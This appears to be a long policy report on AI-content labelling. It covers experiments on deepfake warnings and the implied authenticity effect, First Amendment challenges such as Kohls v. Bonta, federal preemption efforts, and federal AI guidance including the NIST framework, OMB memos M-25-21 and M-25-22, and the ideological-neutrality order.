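The figure was 10.4 percent in a comparison group that saw a version in which noise drowned out the confession. The specific warning therefore removed only about half of the deepfake's influence. Among people who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake, 44.7 percent still relied on it to find the man guilty.

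Each group had only 34 to 40 people, so the percentages are rough. The fictional story is a larger problem, because some participants may have answered the way moviegoers do when they call a character guilty while knowing that an actor is playing him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

A larger follow-up had the same weakness and a similar result. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. The warning stated that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was "likely to be false". People who saw the video with this warning still thought the politician guiltier than did people who had only read about the crash. Telling viewers that the witness had past fraud convictions helped,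 but together with the warning it reduced the video's effect by only about half. People may keep the story they have because the warning casts doubt on the only suspect's guilt without offering another suspect.

### The implied authenticity effect

Labels can also change how people see unlabeled content. Suppose a feed contains 80 genuine photographs and 20 AI-made pictures. Without labels, any picture has a 20 percent chance of being AI-made. If the platform labels 10 of the AI pictures, 10 of the remaining 90 pictures are AI-made, or about 11 percent, so viewers have reason to trust an unlabeled picture slightly more. But viewers who assume that the platform labeled every AI picture will put the chance at zero and mistake the remaining 10 for genuine photographs. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect.

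*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested how labels affect belief among 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of those six images had labels. Labeling an image reduced people's belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. The labels also made unlabeled images seem more authentic, by about a fifth as much.

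Whether labels do more good than harm may therefore depend on how many AI pictures get one. Suppose people believe 50 percent of AI pictures when there are no labels, a label lowers this to 40 percent, and seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in unlabeled AI pictures to 52 percent. The 10-point fall and 2-point rise match the five-to-one ratio in the German experiment. The table shows how many of 100 AI pictures a typical viewer would believe.

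| AI pictures labeled | Labeled and believed | Unlabeled and believed | Total believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 14 | 5.6 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 46.0 |
| 67 | 26.8 | 17.2 | 44.0 |

With these numbers, a platform that labels fewer than one in six AI pictures leaves its users slightly worse off. The 14 and 67 percent rows use the rates for Instagram and LinkedIn from Indicator's March 2026 audit. The example probably exaggerates the harm at low rates, because people who rarely see a label have less reason to rely on one. It also leaves out the benefit of greater trust in genuine photographs.

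Altay and Gilardi found no sign of this effect for headlines, even when only half of the AI-written ones had labels. But Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a related problem with images. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge true and false claims in 24 posts, each with a human-made or AI-made image. When some posts had AI labels, people were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made photographs. Better detection of AI images would not fix this, since those photographs need no AI label.

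### When people doubt what is true

In the same experiment, labels led to the opposite error, making people less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images. Labels helped people reject false claims with AI-made images only a little, from 82.1 percent correct without a label to 84.9 percent with one. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

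Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China AI-written posts about food and health. A red notice at the top made accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible. No other experiment described here found that a label made false content more believable, so this result should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

Mistaken labels also reduce trust in genuine content. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, people trusted human-written headlines less when wrongly told they were AI-generated. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, calling the real confession a deepfake cut the share of people who relied on it from 89.7 to 65.8 percent, although the drop was much smaller in a third experiment with a different video.

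Public figures can exploit this doubt. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court, where a commander filmed giving an unlawful order could say someone had cloned his voice. Even if the judges did not believe him, the claim could delay the trial and force both sides to pay for experts.

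Blaming AI for a damaging recording does not always convince the public. The Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol did so in 2023, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026). Many people distrusted his statement, and one told him he was not important enough for anyone to fake his voice.

### Choosing the words and the place

Process labels are easier to apply on a large scale, because software can read a hidden mark and add the words "AI-generated". A harm label requires someone to decide that the content is misleading, which takes time and invites disputes. The experiments support putting a neutral process label on AI content in general, and a clear warning, rather than just "AI-generated", on the smaller amount that fact-checkers have found to be false or misleading.

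A process label should also show how much of the work AI did. Altay and Gilardi found that people took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the whole article. When they told readers that AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft, the label no longer had a measurable effect on belief. A newspaper that uses AI to tidy its grammar therefore has good reason to object to carrying the same label as a site with no human writers.

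Explaining a labeling policy may not stop people from placing unearned trust in unlabeled content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that in earlier research on fact-checking labels, unlabeled items gained credibility even after researchers had explained the policy. A positive label for authentic material might help more. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on some videos with Content Credentials, but such labels could make people doubt genuine videos that lack them.

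Placement matters because a label has no effect on people who don't see it. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they had missed the banner at first, even though they had only one post to look at. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, which few platforms would do for every AI video. A full-screen warning makes most sense for a dangerous fake. On harmless AI content, it would probably increase the unwanted effects too.

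General warnings that fakes exist are a bad choice. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning did not make people more likely to identify the deepfake, but it made them doubt the real confession. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), researchers told viewers that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6 percent picked out the single fake, while nearly half wrongly suspected more than one video.

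*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people engaged less with AI-labeled posts. If that is common, labels give creators who depend on views a reason to hide their use of AI.

### Provenance for people who check

Supporters of provenance data can reply that these experiments tested the wrong audience. A photo editor who checks the flood picture's signed record before publication protects all readers, including those who would ignore a label. A court can ask an expert to examine a recording's signature instead of relying on the defendant's denial. Platforms can use hidden marks to find AI content and remove or demote harmful material. California kept these marks when it dropped its visible-label requirement.

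This is a good argument for keeping provenance data, since these uses don't depend on how a casual viewer reacts to a label. The experiments did not test editors or judges, though, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. It also depends on the record surviving and on someone checking it.

Wider use of signatures would also have a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability a viewer still assigns to a genuine recording being fake after making every available check. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recordings of politicians in circulation are fake. A detector catches 80 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine recordings, so 855 genuine recordings and 20 fakes pass. A recording that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being fake.

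Now suppose 80 percent of the genuine recordings have signatures that nobody can forge. Those recordings are safe from false denials, but the unsigned recordings that pass the detector are now 171 genuine ones and the same 20 fakes, so the chance that any one of them is fake rises to about 10 percent. Politicians could avoid that doubt by using cameras that sign their recordings, but a bystander who films a crime on an old phone could not.

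## Can labelling laws survive in court and in Congress?

A law that requires a business to tell customers that its chatbot is software will probably survive a free speech challenge, as will most rules on hidden marks in AI-generated content. Federal courts in California and Montana have already ruled against laws requiring labels on political satire and attack advertisements. Congress could override even the state labeling laws that courts uphold, but it has not done so, and President Trump's December 2025 order cannot override them by itself.

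### Why a required label is a free speech problem

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. A court reviewing a labeling law has to answer four questions:

1. **Does the law compel speech?** A label is a statement, so a law that requires one usually does.
2. **Is the speech commercial?** Advertisements are the clearest example, but some courts also count facts that help customers compare products. If the speech is not commercial, the court normally applies strict scrutiny.
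3. **Is the required statement purely factual and uncontroversial?** If not, the state loses the benefit of the most lenient test, though the law may still pass an intermediate one.
4. **Is the requirement unjustified or unduly burdensome?** Even a true statement can fail here if it is so large or long that it crowds out the speaker's own message.

The answers determine which of three tests the law has to pass.

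| Test | Applies to | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Required statements outside commerce | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech in general | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

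The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case, *Zauderer*. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could make him add that fact.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court made the test harder to use. California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that companies can now argue that even a factual disclosure is too controversial for lenient review.

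Judges have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington, Montana and other western states, upheld a local notice about cell phone radiation. Later panels rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

A label saying that AI made a picture states a fact that the toolmaker can check, so it should usually count as uncontroversial. The person who posted the picture may dispute a warning that it could mislead people, because that is a judgment. Such warnings are therefore harder to require by law, even though they work better against deception. In experiments, they tended to reduce belief more than plain AI labels did.

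### Satire and political attacks

In July 2024 the satirist Christopher Kohls posted a fake campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Newsom responded that such videos should be illegal. On September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

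One of the new laws, AB 2839, let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue the person who distributed it. Satirists could protect themselves only by showing a disclaimer throughout the video, in text at least as large as the video's largest text. On Kohls's video, the disclaimer would have filled the whole frame.

Two weeks later, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). He applied strict scrutiny because satire is not commercial speech. He added that the disclaimer would fail even the lenient test because of its size.

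Mendez's final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) struck down the whole law on several grounds. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but said the state had not shown that less restrictive methods, such as fact-checking, defamation suits or a narrower ban on lies about when and where to vote, would fail. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". He also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. Finally, he found it unconstitutionally vague because nobody can say in advance what will harm a candidate's prospects.

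California asked Mendez to keep the disclaimer requirement by striking only the rule on text size. He refused, because the remaining law would have required labels on jokes but not on serious attempts to deceive. In 2024 he had left in place a rule that audio carry a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes. He struck down that rule too in 2025, because it applied only to candidates' recordings of themselves.

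A state could try again with a small label on all deceptive election media. Mendez wrote in 2024 that a narrow enough labeling rule might be constitutional. But such a rule would still face strict scrutiny when applied to satire, and a judge could again decide that fact-checking was enough.

In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled against Montana in a case about a political mailer, finding that the state's law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content was likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026; Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The ruling protects only a former state lawmaker and his political action committee (O'Neil, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026), so Montana can presumably still enforce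 the law against other people.

These rulings do not bind courts in other states, but they are a warning to any state whose law, like Florida's, covers only damaging fakes. Widening such a law to cover flattering fakes would weaken the viewpoint objection, but the state would then be regulating more political speech.

### Hidden marks

A requirement to embed a hidden mark is much easier to defend than a requirement to label satire. The mark California requires holds only a few plain facts about a file's origin, and it covers nothing on the screen. A state could argue that data people do not see is not speech. That argument is weaker when the law also requires a tool for reading the data, because the mark then looks more like a published statement.

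A case about another California law, AB 2013, is the best guide to how a court would treat such marks. The law requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the March ruling, in which Judge Jesus Bernal left the law in force. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models.

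Bernal used the *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has seldom applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning under this stricter test once both sides had produced evidence. xAI appealed. In July 2026 California was defending the ruling before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. CAIDP expected a decision later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

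If courts apply *Central Hudson* to hidden marks, a state will need evidence that the marks work. They help few people if they disappear during an upload or if platforms do not display them. The duties California places on large platforms from January 2027 should therefore make its marks easier to defend.

California's defence also depends on the purpose it gives for the law. Experiments on labels give only modest support to the claim that marks prevent deception. There is better evidence that labels tell people how content was made, but according to Bernal, "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a strong enough reason to compel speech. California's best argument may be that people need to know where a recording came from before they rely on it, much as buyers of a used car need to know its mileage.

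Courts in different parts of the country may also treat disclosure laws differently. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. In August 2026 a federal judge upheld New York's law on disclosing content-moderation policies, as Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reported. Neither law concerns AI labels, but a company challenging an AI labelling law would probably prefer to sue in California.

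### Chatbot notices

A notice that a chatbot is software is the easiest of the three kinds of disclosure to defend. When a furniture chain's sales chatbot "Emma" tells a shopper that it is an AI, the statement is commercial, factual and short. Maine's law, like California's new one for large companies, requires the notice only when a reasonable customer could be misled, so the requirement should get lenient review even from a judge who thinks *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that prevent deception.

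New York's rule for companion chatbots is slightly more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it requires repeated notices even for users who know they are talking to software. A judge might ask for evidence that the repetition helps. But a notice required on a bot that campaigns for a candidate could face strict scrutiny, because the bot sells nothing.

California's rule against chatbots claiming to be conscious when talking to children is also harder to defend than a notice requirement. It restricts what a chatbot says instead of adding a fact, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious. The state has a strong interest in protecting children, but it could not rely on *Zauderer* to defend the rule.

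### Why an order cannot void a state law

Federal law can still preempt a state law that passes these tests. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one.

Mendez struck down the other law in the Kohls dispute, AB 2655, in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The law would have made platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. He based the ruling on Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. California appealed, and by March 2026 both sides had filed their main briefs, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's lawyers.

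The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not a president's instructions to his own officials. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law with a rule, but only if Congress has given it authority over the subject.

### The December 2025 order, step by step

Trump's order therefore tries to reach state AI laws indirectly, through five main steps:

1. **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and did so in January 2026. In August the Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. It did so through a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of a case but does not decide it.
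2. **A list of state laws.** The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" state AI laws. These were to include laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment, a description that could fit some labeling laws. There is no confirmed published list. A list would not repeal anything, but two of the other steps depend on it.
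3. **The Federal Trade Commission.** The agency was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI systems alter truthful output. A federal proposal reported in July 2026 seems to belong to this step. It targeted state laws over ideology and cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Labels fit this theory poorly, because they add a true statement and leave the output as it was.
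4. **The Federal Communications Commission.** After the Commerce list, the agency was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It has no such standard in force. Its authority is also doubtful, because Congress gave it power over communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, not over AI models in general.
5. **Grants.** The Commerce Department was to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on its list, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions. No state is known to have lost a grant over a labeling law. Courts also require that grant conditions be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and a link between rural internet cables and AI labels would be hard to show.

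None of these steps had voided a state labeling law by early December 2026. They may still discourage legislators from passing new ones, since a state needs time and money to fight even a weak federal lawsuit.

The Justice Department set up another AI task force in November (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its stated job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is different from challenging state laws.

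The order also directed White House officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but not child safety rules. That exception would probably protect notices for children who use companion chatbots.

### The attempts in Congress

Congress has considered preemption several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again seeking support for similar language that November. Trump signed his order a few weeks later.

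On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the most detailed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI.

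In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. State attorneys general could still enforce those standards.

A document from Trahan's office said the draft would preempt AB 2013 and the watermarking part of California's AI Transparency Act. The table shows how the line between development and use would probably affect other labelling laws.

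| State rule | Probable effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| California's hidden marks, AI companies' duty | Preempted at least in part |
| Washington's hidden marks | Preempted for the same reason |
| California's duties on platforms and camera makers | Survive |
| Notices on chatbots | Survive as rules on use |
| Labels on advertisements, including political ones | Survive as rules on use |

The entries on marks could be disputed. Marking is usually a separate step from building the model, so a state could argue that its rule concerns deployment. A court would give more weight to the statute's wording than to a document from one sponsor's office. California has also rewritten its Act since June, and any final bill would have to account for the new version.

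If Trahan's office is right, the draft would end state requirements for hidden marks, which have a good chance of surviving in court, but keep those for political disclaimers, which have fared badly there. California would still require platforms to display provenance data, but state law would no longer require AI companies to supply it.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would replace a minimum for state protections with a federal maximum. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although three of the six members who released it were Democrats. Obernolte said he wanted comments before formally introducing a bill.

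### After the November 2026 midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A bill that only blocks state laws has little chance now, because many Democrats opposed preemption even when it came with new safety rules.

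Strict federal rules would face a different obstacle, because any bill must get past a president who favors light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, far more than the Democrats will have alone. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as an opening for modest legislation. But Congress could equally pass no law, which would leave the states in charge.

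In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework on AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Their request does not imply that they would give up state rules.

### One national rule or many state rules?

The case for a national rule is strongest for technical requirements. A picture made in Texas can reach viewers in every state, and its maker cannot attach a different mark for each state. California and Washington already define minor edits differently, so the same edit may need a mark in one state and not in the other. Large companies can pay lawyers to follow the differences, but a small developer may stop offering its model in the stricter state.

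Supporters of state rules reply that the differences are often manageable. A company can use one marking system that meets the strictest rule, and shared standards such as C2PA reduce the cost. They also doubt that Congress would replace the state laws with anything, since its general labeling bills have all failed so far. Preemption without a federal labeling rule would give companies uniformity, but no marks would be required anywhere.

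The main argument for state rules is that legislators can try different approaches and correct mistakes quickly. California replaced its original duties for AI companies less than two months after they began, which Congress would have struggled to do. Opponents answer that these experiments burden the whole country, because companies often apply one state's rule everywhere, including in states like Ohio, whose voters have no say in how California defines a minor edit.

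The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so a federal law requiring disclaimers on satire would face the same objections as California's. A national rule would let the courts settle the question in fewer cases, but a single defeat would remove the rule for the whole country.

The best way to divide labelling rules between Congress and the states is probably by type of label. Hidden marks stay in a file wherever it is sent and depend on shared technical standards, so they suit a federal rule, provided that Congress writes one before it blocks state rules. Notices on chatbots and advertisements suit state rules because they are easier to adapt to each place, and a company that already knows where its customers live can follow different rules without rebuilding its product.

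## What do the federal ethical guidelines for AI say?

The federal guidelines call for AI that is safe, fair, secure and under human control, but they mostly leave each organization to decide what those words mean for its own systems. They are generally voluntary for private companies. Federal agencies must follow two memos that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, which require testing, human oversight and a way to appeal when AI strongly affects people's rights or safety. A separate order requires the language models that agencies buy to be politically neutral.

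### A hospital buys a triage model

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has the most practical detail of the federal guidelines. It lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable; protective of privacy; and fair. It divides the work of achieving them into four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage.

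Suppose a city hospital wants to buy a model that reads nurses' notes on patients arriving in the emergency room and flags those who need a doctor at once. The staff could apply the four functions like this:

1. **Govern.** The managers make the chief nurse responsible for the model and decide who may switch it off. They also set a limit: the model may miss no more than 10 percent of urgent patients, overall or in any large group. This step yields a signed policy, a responsible person and a limit that predates the test.
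2. **Map.** Staff write down what the model is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. They discover that a fifth of the hospital's urgent patients speak little English, while the vendor trained the model mostly on notes about English speakers. They now have a description of the risks and can decide whether the purchase is still worth pursuing.
3. **Measure.** Staff run the model on the records of 10,000 past visits, 500 of which turned out to be urgent. This gives them test results for the hospital's own patients, which the vendor's brochure could not.
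4. **Manage.** The managers decide what to do about the results, record their reasons and keep checking the model after it goes into use. The evidence from this step is a written decision, monthly test results and a log of mistakes.

The third step might produce these figures:

| Urgent patients | Number | Flagged by the model | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 400 | 372 | 93 percent |
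| Speak little English | 100 | 78 | 78 percent |
| **All** | **500** | **450** | **90 percent** |

The model just meets the hospital's limit overall, but it misses 22 percent of urgent patients who speak little English. With only 100 such patients, the true share flagged could plausibly be between about 70 and 86 percent, which is still too low. The hospital could reject the model, ask the vendor to retrain it, or use it only for fluent English speakers while nurses assess everyone else as before.

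Staff would also need to count false alarms. If the model flagged 8 percent of the 9,500 other patients, 760 of its 1,210 flags would be wrong, and busy nurses might start to ignore it.

The hospital in this example chose the 10 percent limit itself. NIST does not say how much risk is acceptable, so another hospital could set a limit of 30 percent, complete all four steps and buy the same model without changes. A hospital's statement that it follows the framework therefore means little unless the hospital also discloses its limits and test results. Even so, some state laws let companies cite the framework in their defense.

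### The generative AI profile and the planned revision

In July 2024 NIST published a profile, which adapts the framework to generative AI. It describes 12 risks, including confident false statements, leaks of private data and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions for dealing with them. If the hospital's model also summarized each patient's condition, staff could use the profile to plan further tests, such as comparing a sample of summaries with the original notes and counting the invented symptoms.

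The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March presentation, lists the task. The web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. Organizations are still using the 2023 text until NIST finishes the revision.

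The effect will depend on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. Deleting a recommendation for diverse teams would not change the hospital's test, but deleting fairness from the seven qualities might, because a hospital that looked only at the overall result would conclude the model was good enough. The 2024 profile would need heavier editing if NIST applied the same instruction to it, because one of its 12 risks concerns misinformation and another concerns the environment.

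### Which guidelines are in force?

The table compares the main federal texts as of December 2026.

| Text | Author and date | Audience | Main values | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles for AI | Defense Department, 2020 | The military | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable | Internal policy, apparently never repealed |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | White House science office, 2022 | Anyone whose automated systems affect the public | Safety, protection from discrimination, privacy, explanation, a human alternative | Never binding, and no longer White House policy |
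| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, 2023 | Any organization | The seven qualities of trustworthy AI | Voluntary, under revision |
| M-25-21, on using AI | Budget office, 2025 | Federal agencies | Innovation, governance, public trust | Binds agencies |
| M-25-22, on buying AI | Budget office, 2025 | Federal agencies | Competition, protection of government data, American products | Binds agencies and reaches suppliers through contracts |
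| Neutrality order and memo M-26-04 | President and budget office, 2025 | Agencies that buy language models | Truth-seeking, ideological neutrality | Binds agencies and reaches suppliers through contracts |

The first two texts consist mostly of values. The Defense Department's principle of governable AI, for example, requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Blueprint gave more examples of good practice, but a person who lost a benefit because of faulty software could not sue under it.

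*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, describes the budget office's memos as "intermediate instruments", which turn such principles into procedures an agency can carry out. For example, M-25-21 requires agencies to offer people a remedy or an appeal, which is a version of the Blueprint's human alternative. This requirement applies only when a federal agency uses the AI.

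The 2025 memos replaced two from the Biden administration. Brookings' *New OMB Memos Signal Continuity in Federal AI Policy* found the guidance on using AI similar to the earlier version. The emphasis changed, however. A White House fact sheet (2025) calls each agency's chief AI officer a "change agent" and AI advocate, and agencies must now publish strategies for removing obstacles to AI.

M-25-22 covers federal agencies' purchases of AI. It builds on Executive Order 13960 from Trump's first term, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*. Under the memo, agencies should avoid contracts that tie them to one supplier and should not let suppliers train commercial products on government data without permission.

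### Duties for high-impact AI

Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" when an agency uses its output as a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Some uses count as high-impact unless the agency shows otherwise, including assessing patients' risks (Winston & Strawn, *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, 2025). The memo places no duties on the city hospital in the example, but it would on a Veterans Affairs hospital that bought the same triage model.

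Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* counts seven minimum practices for such uses. The veterans' hospital would have to:

- test the model before using it
- complete a written assessment of its likely effects
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes
- train the staff who use it
- make sure a person can step in
- offer patients a remedy or an appeal
- seek the views of users and the public

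Agencies had one year to comply, until April 2026. Each agency must have a plan to suspend any high-impact system that performs badly until the problem is fixed. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk, it must stop using the system altogether, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). The memo also requires a process for independent review before an official accepts a system's remaining risks.

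The chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular use after finding that following the practice would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still justified. At the veterans' hospital, a waiver might let doctors start using the model during an epidemic before the full assessment was ready. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

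Small, short pilot projects can also be exempt if the officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and staff follow the minimum practices where practicable.

These exceptions are reasonable, but the official who grants them is also responsible for promoting AI throughout the agency. An officer under pressure to show progress has a reason to see an inconvenient test as an obstacle. Public disclosure is the main check on this. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that agencies must give their reasons for each waiver and publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

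The inventories are better evidence of how much agencies use AI than of whether they comply with the rules. The Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Across the government, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses for 2024 and, under the Biden administration's similar rules, classed over 200 of them as affecting rights or safety. The budget office gave agencies extra time to meet the requirements for many of those 200, which suggests that compliance was slow even before the rules changed.

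An agency also writes its own inventory entries, decides which uses are high-impact, runs the tests and reports the results. A short list of high-impact systems could therefore mean that the agency is cautious about using AI or that it reads the definition narrowly. The veterans' hospital, for example, might argue that its nurses make the decisions and the model only advises them. Without an outside audit, a reader of the inventory could not tell whether that was true.

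The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* found that agencies and suppliers also have trouble working out when in a purchase to assess risks. If the veterans' hospital discovers the gap between patient groups only after signing the contract, it has less power to make the vendor fix it. NIST plans further guidance on using its framework to meet the budget office's requirements, according to a presentation by the agency's Schlenoff.

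M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, so its rules on testing and appeals do not apply to much of the most dangerous AI the government uses.

### The order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty.
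- **Ideological neutrality:** developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can easily see them.

The budget office explained how to apply these principles in memo M-26-04 that December. When an agency buys a chatbot, the contract must require it to meet both principles. The supplier must provide its rules of use, basic information about the model, guidance for users and a way for staff to report biased answers. If the supplier violates the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the chatbot. The order lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing instructions and test results, and discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights.

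Supporters argue that the software public servants use, like public servants on duty, should not favor one side in politics. They can point to a failure in early 2024, when Google's image generator produced racially diverse pictures of historical groups that had been white, apparently because the company had overcorrected for a bias in the other direction. The order also leaves companies free to sell a different model to customers outside the federal government.

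Critics reply that the order takes a side while claiming neutrality. The only ideology it singles out is DEI, in which it includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" that researchers study and dispute. A supplier worried about losing its contract might train its model to avoid a benefits officer's question about whether a rule has affected black and white applicants differently. Because training separate models is expensive, a change made for the government could also reach ordinary users.

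Neutrality is a sound goal, but the order's wording is a poor way to secure it. It would be fairer to ask a model matched questions, some based on claims that Democrats tend to favor and others on claims that Republicans tend to favor, and check whether it applies the same standard of evidence to both. The federal testing center already checks Chinese models for political bias, so the government knows how to run this kind of test. The disclosure rules are the most useful part of the policy because they let outsiders look for bias in any direction.

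### The Defense Department and Anthropic

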